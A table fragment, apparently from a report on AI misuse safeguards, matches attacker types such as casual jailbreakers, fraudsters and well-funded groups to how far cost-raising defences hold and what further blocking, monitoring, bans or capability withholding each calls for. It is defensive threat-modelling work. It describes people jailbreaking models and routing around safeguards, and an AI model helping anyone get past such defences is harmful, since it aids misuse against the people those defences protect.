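| Fraudster who earns a little from each of many victims | Suffices if a success costs more than it earns, even after reuse | Regular checks for cheaper methods |
| Criminal who picks out wealthy or important targets | Suffices for ordinary targets, but not for those who stand out | Stronger blocking and monitoring for the visible targets |
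| Casual user looking for an easy jailbreak | Usually suffices until someone publishes one that works | Fast repairs |
| Novice willing to spend months on serious harm | Buys time | Monitoring, bans, and a plan to restrict access before the project can succeed |
| Anyone who could cause serious harm within days or with a few answers | Too little, because repairs would come too late | Blocking before the answer arrives, or withholding the capability if blocking is unreliable |
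| Well-funded group that values one success very highly | Buys a little time at most | Blocking and monitoring, with the most dangerous capabilities withheld |
| Attacker who can switch to a less protected tool | Buys time until that tool is good enough | Safeguards on the other tools where possible, and preparation for the attack itself |
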